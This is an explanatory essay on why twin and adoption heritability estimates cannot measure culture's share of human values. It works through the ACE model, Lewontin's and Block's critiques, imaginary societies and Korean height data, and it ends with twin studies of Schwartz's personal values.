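# Why heritability estimates cannot measure culture's share of human values

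## Heritability, twin and adoption studies, and three meanings of "culture's share"

Heritability is a statistic from population genetics. It is the fraction of the variation in a trait, in one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences among its members. Breeders have used it since the 1930s to predict how much milk yield or seed production will respond to selection, and psychologists later applied it to people. Researchers in behaviour genetics, who rely mostly on studies of twins and adopted children, have spent the past half century estimating the heritability of intelligence, depression, divorce and, eventually, values. Values are abstract goals, such as security or equality, that affect what people choose and do.

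In *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all published twin studies of human values. The statistically significant heritabilities ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 percent, and the environment that family members share generally had weaker effects. These results do not show that culture contributes little to values, for reasons that depend on what the percentages are percentages of. Some readers infer that it does contribute little, because they assume culture reaches children through their homes, and growing up in the same home does little to make two people's values alike, while having the same genes does a good deal. People have even used this inference as evidence in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, where people disagree about how much of those values is innate.

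### What heritability measures

A trait, which geneticists call a phenotype, is anything one can observe or measure in a person, such as height, a diagnosis, or a score on a questionnaire about duty. Variance measures how much people differ in a trait. It is the average of the squared distances between each person's value and the population's mean. Four people who answer 2, 4, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale have a mean of 4 and a variance of (4 + 0 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 2.

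The harder notion is genotypic value, and most explanations hurry past it. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight, in *So you think you can heritable?*, explains it with an experiment that nobody could run. Make a million embryonic clones of one person, implant them in randomly chosen women around the world who were about to become pregnant anyway, wait 25 years and average the clones' heights. That average is the person's genotypic height, the height that someone with this DNA typically reaches across the environments that actually exist. Heritability then compares two variances:

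heritability = variance of genotypic values / variance of the trait

For the height of adults worldwide, dynomight puts the genetic variance at roughly 40 square centimetres and the total variance at roughly 50, which gives a heritability of 0.8. This ratio describes a population, not an individual, so it does not mean that 148 of a person's 185 centimetres come from genes and the other 37 from food.

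In another of dynomight's examples, the heritability of speaking Turkish is close to zero. A Turkish baby who grows up in a Korean household speaks Korean, so nearly everyone on earth has the same genotypic value for the trait, about 0.011, the fraction of humanity that speaks Turkish. Dynomight guesses that speaking English is about 30 percent heritable, because many people learn it as a second language, those who do tend to have more schooling, and schooling is itself partly heritable. People learn both languages from other people, so two traits can be equally cultural and have quite different heritabilities.

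Genes can also affect people through other people's customs. Byrnes's *Heritability: Five Battles* repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, in which a society despises red-haired children. Mothers underfeed them, classmates bully them, and schools discriminate against them. These children would probably grow up with low IQ scores, and genes for red hair would look like genes for IQ. The cause is a cultural prejudice, but the effect is still counted as genetic in the heritability estimate. If the prejudice ended, this part of the heritability would disappear.

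Geneticists call the ratio above broad-sense heritability because it includes every effect of genes. Narrow-sense heritability counts only additive effects, in which each gene variant contributes the same amount whatever the other variants are. The remaining genetic effects come from combinations, as when one variant of a gene masks another, or a variant matters only in the presence of a different gene. Genes can also have different effects in different environments, and can be correlated with particular environments, as when plants that tend to grow tall also send their roots into richer soil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that these complications are never small enough to ignore, so nobody can cleanly divide the variance between genes and environment. Most philosophers of biology have sided with him,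 and Neven Sesardic has criticized them for it at length. This dispute matters less to the question of culture than one might expect, because even a perfectly accurate heritability would still be a ratio of variances.

### How twins yield the numbers

Researchers cannot run experiments with randomly assigned human clones, so they study twins instead. Identical (monozygotic, MZ) twins share practically all their DNA. Fraternal (dizygotic, DZ) twins, like other full siblings, share about half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds of twins normally grow up together in the same home. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, the extra resemblance should come from their greater genetic similarity.

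The ACE model, the standard tool since the late 1970s, turns this into arithmetic. It splits the variance of a trait into three fractions that add up to 1. A stands for additive genetic effects. C stands for the common or shared environment: whatever, apart from genes, makes children of one family more alike than two random members of the sample. E is the non-shared environment, everything that makes children of one family differ for reasons other than genes, and it includes errors of measurement. Identical twins have all of A and all of C in common, while fraternal twins have half of A and all of C. If r is the correlation between the twins in a pair, then

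rMZ = A + C

rDZ = A/2 + C

Subtracting one line from the other leaves half of A, and the rest follows:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.50 on some attitude and fraternal twins at 0.25. Then A is 0.50, C is 0 and E is 0.50, so half the variance is associated with genes and none with the shared environment. If the fraternal twins had correlated at 0.40 instead, A would drop to 0.20 and C would rise to 0.30. The split between A and C depends on the gap between the two correlations. Hagenbeek, Hirzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Maximizing the value of twin studies in health and behaviour*, explain that the basic design also assumes that parents mate at random and that the environments relevant to the trait are as similar for fraternal twins as for identical ones. Both assumptions are somewhat doubtful for politics and religion.

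The name "shared environment" is misleading, because C covers much less than everything siblings live through together. The geneticist Alexander Gusev, in a *Book Review* of a recent work on the nature-nurture debate, gives the example of a divorce that both children go through. If they compete for their parents' favour, and one gains by it while the other suffers, the divorce has made them less alike, and its effect counts towards E. An experience counts towards C only if it pushes siblings in the same direction and away from the rest of the sample. The language, laws and manners that every pair of twins in the study shares therefore don't count towards C, because they cannot make twins any more alike than two strangers in the study.

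### Adoption

Adoption separates genes from upbringing more directly. A child adopted soon after birth shares genes with one family and a home with another. Unrelated children who grow up in the same adoptive home share only C, so their correlation estimates C directly. Full siblings who grow up in different homes share only half of A, so doubling their correlation gives A. The same logic helps explain why children resemble their parents. Children of depressed mothers are more often depressed, but a mother who raises her own child provides both genes and a home. If children whom depressed mothers gave up for adoption have the same raised risk, living with a depressed parent did not cause it.

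According to Byrnes, a C near zero for adult personality means that knowing about an adoptive household, including whether the parents divorced, had drug problems or paid for private schools, barely helps predict how anxious or happy an adopted baby will be as an adult. This applies to developed countries, outside of grinding poverty. The result concerns the differences between the homes in the study, not the effects of what all those homes had in common.

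The meta-analysis *Heritability of personality* found an average heritability of 0.47 in twin studies but only 0.22 in family and adoption studies. The difference may come from the effects of gene combinations, which identical twins share in full and other relatives share much less. If so, doubling the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins overstates A and understates C, which is why Byrnes trusts adoption studies more than twin studies for estimating C.

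### Three laws and a very large average

By the end of the twentieth century the results had become monotonous enough for the psychologist Eric Turkheimer to state them as laws. Turkheimer, in *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000), gave these:

1. "All human behavioral traits are heritable."
2. Growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes have.
3. Genes and families together still leave a substantial portion of the variation in complex behavioural traits unexplained.

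The laws correspond to A, C and E. Turkheimer spent the rest of the article arguing against their apparent literal meaning, that genes matter and families do not. His main point is methodological: because twins have a known degree of genetic similarity, researchers can add up the total effect of genes while knowing next to nothing about how genes act. They cannot do the same for the environment because nobody has "identical environmental twins", people whose experiences match moment by moment.

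In the 1990s many psychologists hoped to explain E by events that happen to only one sibling, such as having a different teacher or being treated differently by a parent. Turkheimer and Mary Waldron reviewed 43 studies that had measured such differences. E accounted for at least half the variance, but the measured differences accounted for a median of less than 2 percent. Turkheimer concluded that experiences of every kind, including the ones siblings share, have effects too unsystematic to trace. If he is right, a small C shows that the things a family does together do not make siblings alike, though they may still influence each sibling. Readers have mostly ignored this part of the article. In *Jayman on the Three Laws of Behavior Genetics*, Turkheimer later complained about people who react to the headline that everything is heritable and skip what the laws mean.

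The largest body of evidence for the laws came fifteen years later. *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) gathered virtually every twin study published between 1958 and 2012. The 2,748 publications covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, many counted more than once. The average reported heritability was 0.49, the average reported shared environment was 0.17, and no trait had an average heritability of zero.

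The twin correlations averaged 0.64 for identical and 0.34 for fraternal pairs, from which the formulas give an A of 0.60 and a C of only 0.04. These differ from the reported figures because of how researchers fit their models. Twin data cannot yield both C and the effects of gene combinations, so researchers use the correlations to choose which of the two to fit. When they fit gene combinations, C enters the average as zero instead of the negative number the formula would have given, which makes the average too high. Polderman and colleagues trusted the correlations more, and judged the data inconsistent with any substantial influence of the shared environment across traits in general. For 69 percent of traits, the correlations fitted a model with no shared environment.

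Less of this carries over to values than the headline suggests, because the average covers eyeballs, blood pressure and body weight as well as behaviour. Turkheimer (2015), in *The Heritability of Everything*, marvelled that anyone had managed the exercise but was ambivalent about it. One of the meta-analysis's 28 groups of traits is named "Social Values". Its heritability was among the lowest, and its reported shared environment was 0.27, well above the average. Identical twins in this group correlated at 0.49 and fraternal twins at 0.41, which by the formulas makes A 0.16 and C 0.33. These last two figures are shaky, because the fraternal correlation rests on 45 traits and has a standard error of 0.06, which the formula for A doubles. Still, anyone who cites the meta-analysis to show that families hardly affect values is using the average across all traits instead of the result for social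 values. Oddly, 69 percent of the studies in this group were also consistent with a model without shared environment. This is weak evidence for that model, because single studies are often too small to rule it out.

The samples were also narrow. A third of the studies used American twins, while 5 percent came from Asia, 0.5 percent from South America and 0.2 percent from Africa. A heritability estimate describes the population in which it was measured, and those populations have been mostly Western.

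### Three questions about culture's share

What counts as a large or small share for culture in human values still needs to be defined, because "culture's share" can refer to three different questions.

One meaning of "culture's share" concerns differences within a population. Danes, for example, disagree about authority, money and God, and we can ask how much of that variation comes from differences in what they have learned from other people. Twin studies can only partly answer this question, because the ACE model has no term for culture. C includes cultural differences between families that make siblings more alike. E includes values that one twin picks up from friends the other never meets, along with errors from careless answers to the questionnaire. If a cautious temperament leads people to join a strict congregation and they learn its values there, some of that learning falls under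 A, because identical twins are more likely than fraternal twins to end up in similar congregations. Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, note that the earliest mathematical models of cultural inheritance already showed how values that parents teach their children could be mistaken for genetic inheritance.

People may instead be asking why the average answer in one country or century is so far from the average in another. Heritability within each population is no guide to this difference between populations. Lewontin imagined planting two handfuls from one sack of mixed seed, one in good soil and the other in poor soil, with the soil uniform within each plot. Every difference in height within a plot is then genetic, but the difference between the plots' averages comes entirely from the soil. dynomight gives the reverse case, two islands with the same way of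 life, where everyone on one carries a gene that makes them about 150 centimetres tall and everyone on the other carries a gene that makes them about 160. The heritability of height is zero on each island, though the gap between the islands is wholly genetic. Pooling the two populations raises the heritability to 50 percent.

The psychologist Arthur Jensen ignored this in 1969 when he argued that the high heritability of IQ within populations made it impossible for social programmes to narrow the gap between White and non-White Americans. Most geneticists criticised him, and the philosopher Ned Block addressed the same confusion in *How Heritability Misleads about Race* (1996), after *The Bell Curve* revived the argument. *The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Learning Abilities and Disabilities*, a monograph by twin researchers, warns that knowing why the members of one group differ from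 each other does not help to explain why two groups have different averages.

The remaining question, about content, is how much of what people value would be absent or different if they had not learned from others, or had learned from people with another culture. Someone who asks how much of human values is innate is asking this, and it has nothing to do with how much people differ from their neighbours. In a town where everybody speaks Turkish, nobody would speak it without learning from others, so culture's share of that content is as large as it could be. But nobody there differs from anybody else in speaking it, so a twin study of the townspeople would have no variance to divide. Byrnes gives the opposite case. Genes are the reason that people have two arms, but the heritability of the number of arms is low, because the few people who have fewer have mostly lost one in an accident. English,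 which everyone learns from others, is probably about 30 percent heritable. Heritability is therefore useless as a measure of how far a trait comes from nature or from teaching. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* called the belief that heritability scores measure innateness "a vulgar fallacy".

Share of content is a real question, but it is less well defined than the question twin studies answer, partly because "innate" has no agreed definition. The current version of the same entry recounts that philosophers have proposed defining it as genetically encoded, as developing the same way in any environment, and as triggered by the environment but not learned from it, while some would drop the word altogether. There may also be no single percentage to find. dynomight compares the question to asking what fraction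 of a language model's skill at fiction comes from its code and what fraction from its training data. Neither can write a story alone, and an engineer would rather describe what happens when one changes and the other doesn't. For human values, the equivalent test is to change the culture without changing the genes, as happens when children grow up outside the society they were born into or when a society changes faster than its gene pool can. In a twin study within one society, most of the culture that this test would need to vary stays the same.

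## A worked example: a norm that everyone shares adds no variance

Suppose that adults in some society rate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far people ought to obey their parents. Write one person's score as

P = m + G + E

The term m is the same for everybody and is the score that the society's common teaching leads an average member to give. G is the number of points by which this person's genes raise or lower the score, compared with the average. E is the number of points that everything else adds or takes away, including the home, friends and misreading a question. This E is a quantity for one person, whereas the E of the ACE model is a fraction of the variance. Because G and E are departures from the average, each has a mean of zero across the society. We also assume that they are uncorrelated and add up, which is the usual simplification in twin studies.

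The mean score is then m, and a person's distance from it is

P − m = G + E

Variance is the average of the squared distances, so

Var(P) = Var(G) + Var(E)

Subtracting the mean removes m before genes or homes enter the calculation. The four people's answers of 2, 4, 4 and 6 have a variance of 2. If a campaign persuades each person to answer one point higher, the answers become 3, 5, 5 and 7, and the variance is still 2.

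The twin correlations lose m in the same way. A correlation is a covariance divided by a variance, and the covariance of twins is the average, over all pairs, of one twin's distance from the mean multiplied by the other's. It is positive when twins tend to fall on the same side of the mean. Each distance is again G + E. Identical twins have the same G, and fraternal twins have half of the genetic variance in common, so

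rMZ = [Var(G) + Cov(E1, E2)] / Var(P)

rDZ = [Var(G)/2 + Cov(E1, E2)] / Var(P)

Here Cov(E1, E2) is the environmental variance the twins share. Neither line contains m. Researchers calculate A, C and E from these two correlations alone, so m cannot affect them. Two societies with average scores of 90 and 10 will yield identical results if their members differ from one another to the same degree and for the same reasons.

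However, m can include genetic effects as well as cultural ones. If practically everyone has genes that dispose them to care for their own children, the effect of those genes is also part of m, and a twin study cannot separate it from the effect of teaching. Real norms may also do more than shift everyone by the same amount. A strict norm might halve every person's distance from the mean. The variance and its genetic and environmental parts would then all fall to a quarter of their original size, leaving heritability unchanged. Heritability changes only if the norm reduces the two parts by different proportions, as can happen when a culture changes.

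### Two societies with the same genes

Arden and Belmont are two imaginary societies with the same mix of genes. Parents and teachers in Arden encourage children to question their elders, and the average adult there scores 30. Parents and teachers in Belmont insist on obedience, and the average adult there scores 70. Within each society the variance is 100, of which 50 is associated with genetic differences and 50 with experiences that twins do not share.

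In both societies, identical twins have a covariance of 50 and a correlation of 0.50, and fraternal twins have a covariance of 25 and a correlation of 0.25. The formulas give an A of 50 percent, a C of zero and an E of 50 percent. Researchers in Arden and Belmont would therefore both report that belief in obedience is moderately heritable and that the shared environment has no effect on it. Yet the two averages are four standard deviations apart (the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 10). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Belmonter will outscore a randomly chosen Ardener about 998 times in 1,000, entirely because of what each has learned.

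Now suppose that another team draws half its twins from each society, always choosing pairs who grew up together. The mean of this sample is 50, so Ardeners are on average 20 points below it and Belmonters 20 points above. This adds 20² = 400 to the variance, which becomes 500. It also adds 400 to the covariance of both kinds of twins, because both members of a pair come from the same society. Identical twins now correlate at 450/500 = 0.90 and fraternal twins at 425/500 = 0.85, which gives

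A = 2(0.90 − 0.85) = 0.10

C = 2(0.85) − 0.90 = 0.80

E = 1 − 0.90 = 0.10

| | Arden | Belmont | Both, in equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Variance | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Correlation of identical twins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Correlation of fraternal twins | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| A | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| E | 50% | 50% | 10% |

Each person's genes, upbringing and opinions are the same across the studies. The genetic variance is 50 each time, which is half of a total variance of 100 but a tenth of a total of 500. If the team subtracted each society's mean from its members' scores before correlating them, the estimates would return to 50 percent, zero and 50 percent.

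The result also depends on how much of the sample comes from each society. If a fraction p of the twins come from Belmont and the two means are d points apart, pooling adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance. With 1 percent Belmonters, it adds only about 16, and C is about 14 percent. A sample from one country that includes a few immigrant families would therefore show little of even a gap this large. Arden and Belmont are an extreme pair, and surveys are needed to measure how far apart real societies are.

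Twin correlations alone, though, cannot show that the 80 percent is culture's share of the belief in obedience, because they would give the same figure if the gap between the societies were genetic. On dynomight's two islands, a gene makes everyone on one island about 10 centimetres taller than everyone on the other, and height is 50 percent heritable in the combined population. Twins there have both parents from the same island, so fraternal twins share the island's gene just as reliably as identical twins do. If the rest of the variation is peculiar to each twin, both correlations are 0.50, and the formulas give an A of zero and a C of 50 percent, which counts a purely genetic gap as shared environment. In the pooled sample from Arden and Belmont, C reflects culture only because the example stipulates that the genes are the same.

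### Arms, toes and native languages

Genes that everyone shares add nothing to the variance either. Byrnes suggests imagining that everyone in the world had the same DNA, and asking how much of the variation in a trait would disappear. Much of the variation in eye colour would, and some of the variation in height, but very little of the variation in the number of arms. Suppose one person in 1,000 has lost an arm in an accident, and one in 100,000 lacks an arm because of a rare gene variant. The variance is then about 0.00101, of which 0.00001 is genetic, so the heritability is about 1 percent. Genes are the reason people have two arms at all, but that shared effect is part of the mean, m, and not the variance.

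Block makes the same point about fingers and toes, whose number varies mostly because of accidents and problems in fetal development, such as those caused by the drug thalidomide. Block calls a characteristic genetically determined if genes code for it and it is bound to develop in any normal environment. Having five toes meets this test but has a low heritability. Wearing earrings was highly heritable when only women did it, because wearers had two X chromosomes and non-wearers had an X and a Y. It became less heritable as men took it up, although it was a custom all along. Moore and Shenk (2016) remark that comparing twins yields "a crisp number" that seems to show what portion of a trait genetic instruction causes. Reading heritability that way would understate the role of genes in having five toes and overstate it in wearing earrings.

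In a footnote, Block discusses a suggestion from the philosopher Elliott Sober that whatever is genetically determined may also be heritable in a wide enough population. The number of toes has low heritability among humans, but its heritability would be high if the population also included animals with other numbers of toes. Block replies that a species with the required difference might not exist, and that widening the population does not resolve the earring example. Pooling Arden with Belmont is the cultural equivalent of Sober's move, and it has the same weakness, because if every existing society taught the same norm equally well, the norm would add no variance even to a sample of the whole world.

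Native language is the cultural counterpart of number of arms. Worldwide, twins who grow up together nearly always share a native language, whether they are identical or fraternal. Both correlations are therefore close to 1, so A is near zero and C is near 100 percent, which here fits what we know about how children learn to speak. But in the town where everybody speaks Turkish, each correlation is zero divided by zero, so A, C and E are undefined. The heritability of height is undefined for the same reason on another of dynomight's islands, where everyone is exactly 165 centimetres tall.

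Most twin studies draw on a single country, so for any norm that nearly everyone there has learned, they have much the same problem as a language study in that town. Their results rarely look odd, because questionnaires focus on matters people disagree about. Designers tend to drop items that everyone answers alike, since those items can't distinguish one person from another. As a result, twins may never be asked about the most widely shared norms.

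### Lewontin's seeds and the height of Koreans

Lewontin's example of two plots of seed, one in good soil and one in poor, has the same structure as the example of Arden and Belmont. Block adds that the stunted plants might have had genes for greater height, but the poor soil more than cancelled the advantage. So we cannot tell from high heritability within groups whether the groups differ genetically or, if they do, in which direction.

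Korea comes close to being a real case. *The biological standard of living of Korean men* reports similar income per head in the north and the south in the nineteenth century and in 1913, although the south had moved ahead by 1940. Pak, Schwekendiek and Kim (2011), in *Height and living standards in North Korea, 1930s–1980s*, compared 6,512 North Korean refugees with South Koreans born at the same time. Refugees born before the peninsula was divided were taller than their southern peers, while those born afterwards were shorter in every cohort. Refugees may not be typical of North Koreans, but if they simply came from the shorter part of the population, the oldest would probably have been short too.

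The food crisis of the 1990s stunted many more children. *The Growth Status of North Korean Refugee Children in China* cites an estimate that, as of 1998, North Korean children were at least 12 centimetres shorter than South Korean ones by age seven. Time's *Are South Koreans Really Bigger Than North Koreans?* puts the general gap at about three inches (7.6 centimetres) and quotes Schwekendiek's view that North and South Koreans "are genetically the same people".

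Height is nevertheless one of the most heritable traits that twin researchers study. *Genetic and environmental influences on adult human height across birth cohorts* (2016) combined data on 143,390 pairs of twins born between 1886 and 1994 in Europe, North America, Australia and East Asia. The heritability estimates ranged from 0.69 to 0.84 for men and from 0.53 to 0.78 for women, with no clear trend over time. Suppose the heritability is 0.80 and the variance is 36 square centimetres in each half of Korea. Living conditions still explain practically all of the gap between the halves, though a heritability of 0.80 might seem to limit them to a fifth of it. Pooling equal numbers of northerners and southerners would add about 14 to the variance and lower the heritability, defined as genetic variance divided by total variance, to 0.57.

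Philosophers have mostly used the seed example against Jensen's argument about race and IQ, and Sesardic (2000), in *Philosophy of Science that Ignores Science*, thinks this is unfair to Jensen. Sesardic grants that the example is correct. On Sesardic's reading, though, Jensen never claimed that heritability within two groups was enough to establish a genetic difference between them. Jensen combined it with separate evidence against each proposed environmental explanation, and wrote in 1969 of "various lines of evidence, no one of which is definitive alone". James Flynn, a leading opponent of Jensen's conclusion, read him the same way.

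This is persuasive as a correction about what Jensen wrote, but his argument then depends on the separate evidence, and Block had already given a reason to distrust any attempt to rule out environmental causes one by one. The average IQ of young Dutch men rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982, far too fast for genetic change, and nobody knew why. An unidentified environmental cause can therefore have a larger effect than the 15-point gap Jensen was trying to explain. In any case, the logic is not in dispute for a gap in values between two societies, since Sesardic and Jensen both accept that heritability within groups cannot settle the cause of a difference between groups.

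### Interaction and locality

Lewontin's objections to heritability went beyond the seed example. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other sets the bricks in it, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of brick and mortar. Genes and environment are like the men in the second case, so it makes no sense to ask how many inches of a man's height come from each.

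Geneticists get around this by asking instead how much of a person's deviation from the average goes with a deviation in genes, and how much with a deviation in environment. Lewontin complains that they have changed the subject "almost without noticing it". A deviation from the mean is not the trait itself, so analyzing the deviation does not amount to analyzing what causes the trait. His equation for the method begins with the same subtraction that removed m from the obedience scores.

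Two problems follow, which philosophers usually call interaction and locality. Interaction means that the effect of a gene depends on the environment, or vice versa. *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* (Lu and Bourrat, 2022) illustrates interaction with imaginary plants of two genotypes, growing in equal numbers at three temperatures. The entries below are average heights in arbitrary units.

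| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Genotype 2, if the effects add | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Genotype 2, if they interact | 27 | 20 | 13 |

When the effects of genotype and temperature add, genotype 2 is 10 units taller at every temperature. The total variance is 41.7, of which 25 is genetic and 16.7 environmental, so the heritability is 0.60. When the effects interact, genotype 2 is 22 units taller at the first temperature and 2 units shorter at the third. The total variance is then 49.7, of which genes alone account for 25, temperature alone for only 0.7, and their interaction for 24. The heritability formula still gives 0.50, and temperature appears to hardly matter, although it changes the height of genotype 2 plants by as much as 14 units.

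Lewontin thought interaction was common. A genotype's norm of reaction is a graph of how it turns out across a range of environments. When Dobzhansky and Spassky measured how well fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures, many of the lines crossed, so a chromosome that did well in the cold might do badly in the heat. Nobody can draw such graphs for complex human traits, because researchers cannot raise the same person in several environments.

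An analysis of variance depends on which genotypes and environments are present in the population, and in what proportions. This dependence is called locality. A small genetic variance may mean that genes have little influence on the trait, or that everyone has the same versions of the genes that matter. A small environmental variance may likewise mean that people are insensitive to their surroundings, or that their surroundings do not vary. Lewontin pointed out that the analysis gives the same result either way, though for most purposes we want to know which is true. For example, a C of zero for obedience in Arden could mean that children absorb none of what every elder teaches, or that they absorb all of it.

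Lewontin's practical worry was that people take a high heritability as a sign that intervention is futile. A trait can have a heritability of 1.0 and still change completely when the environment does. Otherwise, he observed, nobody could ever treat an inborn error of metabolism. One such disorder, phenylketonuria, causes intellectual disability in people who eat a normal diet, but they can avoid the disability by eating little phenylalanine. Lewontin ended the article by urging geneticists to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sober was among the philosophers who took Lewontin's side, and in 1988 he defended the argument as a criticism of using the analysis of variance to assess what genes do in forming an individual's traits.

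### What defenders of heritability can keep

A minority of philosophers think Lewontin demanded too much. *Heritability and Genetic Causation* (Oftedal 2005) restates his argument in two premises: an analysis of variance measures the strength of genetic causes only if genetic and environmental effects are additive, and they seldom are. Sesardic objects that a causal claim about one population is still a causal claim. He also thinks that researchers may extend it to populations in similar environments, that additive effects are less rare than Lewontin supposed, and that heritability is useful in several kinds of research.

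Oftedal accepts that local claims can be causal. Saying that genetic differences make a difference to a trait, here and under present conditions, is a modest causal claim. She is less convinced by the rest. For complex behaviour, it is hard to tell whether two environments are similar in the ways that matter, since a small difference could have a large effect. On additivity, Sesardic mostly cites researchers who found it difficult to detect interactions, which is weaker than evidence that there are none. *Heritability and indirect causation* (Sesardic, 2003) also defends using heritability where genes act through the environment, as in a society that mistreats red-haired children.

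Oftedal explains much of the disagreement with the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. When someone presses a key and a cursor moves across a screen, the keystroke is the triggering cause. The wiring and software are structuring causes. The keystroke would do nothing without them, but people who ask why the cursor moved usually take them for granted. Sesardic looks for triggering causes against a fixed background, while Lewontin worries about what happens when the background changes. A norm that everyone in a society has learned is part of this background, like the software. Tracing cursor movements to keystrokes doesn't show what the cursor would do under different software.

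Bourrat (2019) makes the defence more precise in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*. Bourrat starts from the idea that one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second, and borrows a distinction between potential and actual difference makers. A potential difference maker would change the outcome if somebody altered it. An actual difference maker also varies in the population, and its variation produces some of the variation in the outcome. Heritability concerns only actual difference makers. In Bourrat's example, one of four genotypes raises the risk of skin cancer. The heritability of the risk is zero in a population where nobody has that genotype and positive in one where a third of people have it, although the gene's effect on carriers is the same.

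Bourrat thinks that locality is a poor reason to deny that heritability provides any information about causes. Most causal findings outside fundamental physics depend on background conditions, which may partly explain why psychology experiments often fail to replicate. If locality disqualified heritability, it would disqualify much of psychology too. The remedy is to state the population and conditions a finding describes. But Bourrat warns that even when heritability is high, the background may be a far more important source of variation than the genotype, and that this can go unnoticed because the background does not actually vary.

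Bourrat and Lu have also worked out what intervention a heritability of 0.60 describes. When genes and temperature have additive effects, giving every plant genotype 1 makes the heights 5, 10 and 15 and reduces the variance from 41.7 to 16.7, a fall of 60 percent. In this simple case, heritability is the fraction of the variance that would disappear if the plants did not differ genetically. When genes and temperature interact, the size of the fall depends on which genotype replaces the others. The variance falls by about 66 percent if every plant receives genotype 1 and by about 34 percent if every plant receives genotype 2. The heritability of 0.50 is the average of these two falls.

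Suppose the defenders are right and human values behave like the additive plants, with no interactions. If all the plants grow in a glasshouse at the first temperature, half are 5 units tall and half are 15, so the mean is 10, the variance is 25, and the heritability is 100 percent. If they all grow at the third temperature instead, half are 15 units tall and half are 25. The mean is now 20, but the variance is still 25 and the heritability still 100 percent. The change in temperature doubles the average height, yet temperature accounts for none of the variance within either glasshouse. Removing the genetic differences would remove all the variation, as Lu and Bourrat's interpretation implies, but we would still learn nothing about the effect of temperature.

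So the argument about shared norms requires heritability to be local, but it doesn't require genes and environment to interact, and those who reject Lewontin's more sweeping conclusions can accept it. When effects add, the difference between the genotypes is the same in every environment, here 10 units at every temperature, but heritability can still change. It is 0.60 when the plants grow at three temperatures and 1.00 when they all grow at one. Oftedal is therefore mistaken in writing that researchers can extrapolate heritability estimates from one environment to another when effects add. To discover that temperature matters, a researcher has to compare the glasshouses or move some plants between them.

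## Personal values: twin studies and surveys across countries

Psychologists have used the same questionnaire to survey people's values on a large scale in many countries, and they have given versions of it to twins. This lets us compare the differences within a country with the differences between countries. Most of this work relies on a theory by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

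### Schwartz's ten values and how researchers score them

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, distinguished ten types of values by the goal each expresses and tested this theory on 97 samples from 44 countries. Nine of the ten types fall into four groups.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself), stimulation (novelty and excitement) |
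| Self-enhancement | achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control over people and resources) |
| Conservation | security (safety and stability), conformity (not upsetting others or breaking social rules), tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion) |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

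The tenth, hedonism, belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. People who care a lot about one value tend to care about its neighbours too, while a person who puts great weight on conformity will usually put less on stimulation.

Researchers measure personal values with several questionnaires. In the 56-item Schwartz Value Survey, people rate items such as "equality" or "obedient" as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire is less abstract. People read 40 short descriptions of a person, such as someone who likes to take risks and is always looking for adventures, and answer "How much like you is this person?" on a six-point scale.

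Researchers then usually centre the answers by subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings. Suppose Anna rates benevolence 6, security 5 and power 4, while Ben rates them 4, 3 and 2. Anna's average is 5 and Ben's is 3, so both have centred scores of +1, 0 and −1. Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, give two reasons for centring: some people tick high numbers whatever the question, and, according to the theory, values guide behaviour through their importance relative to one another.

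### What the twin studies found

Twito and Knafo-Noam's review, *Beyond culture and the family*, sorted the published twin studies by Schwartz's four groups of values. In most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on most values. The non-shared environment contributed to every value. The review's best-known heritability range, 24.5 to 85.7 percent, covers only the statistically significant estimates. Small estimates are the least likely to reach significance, so the range makes values look more uniformly heritable than the studies found.

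Individual studies show how much the figures vary. *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values* (Knafo and Spinath), the first twin study of children's values, studied 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. Heritabilities ranged from 28 to 55 percent, and the non-shared environment accounted for the rest. *Values in Middle Childhood* (Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, 2015) tested 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Israel, who sorted 20 cartoon pictures by how important the activities in them were to their lives. Three of the four groups of values were moderately heritable. The fourth, openness to change, was not heritable, and the shared environment accounted for 19 percent of its variance. With so few pairs, chance could explain much of the difference between openness and the other groups.

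| | Genes | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli children: self-transcendence | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| Israeli children: self-enhancement | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Israeli children: conservation | 31% | 0% | 69% |
| Israeli children: openness to change | 0% | 19% | 81% |
| German children: average of eight separate values | 26% | 8% | 65% |
| German children: average of two broad dimensions | 44% | 0% | 56% |
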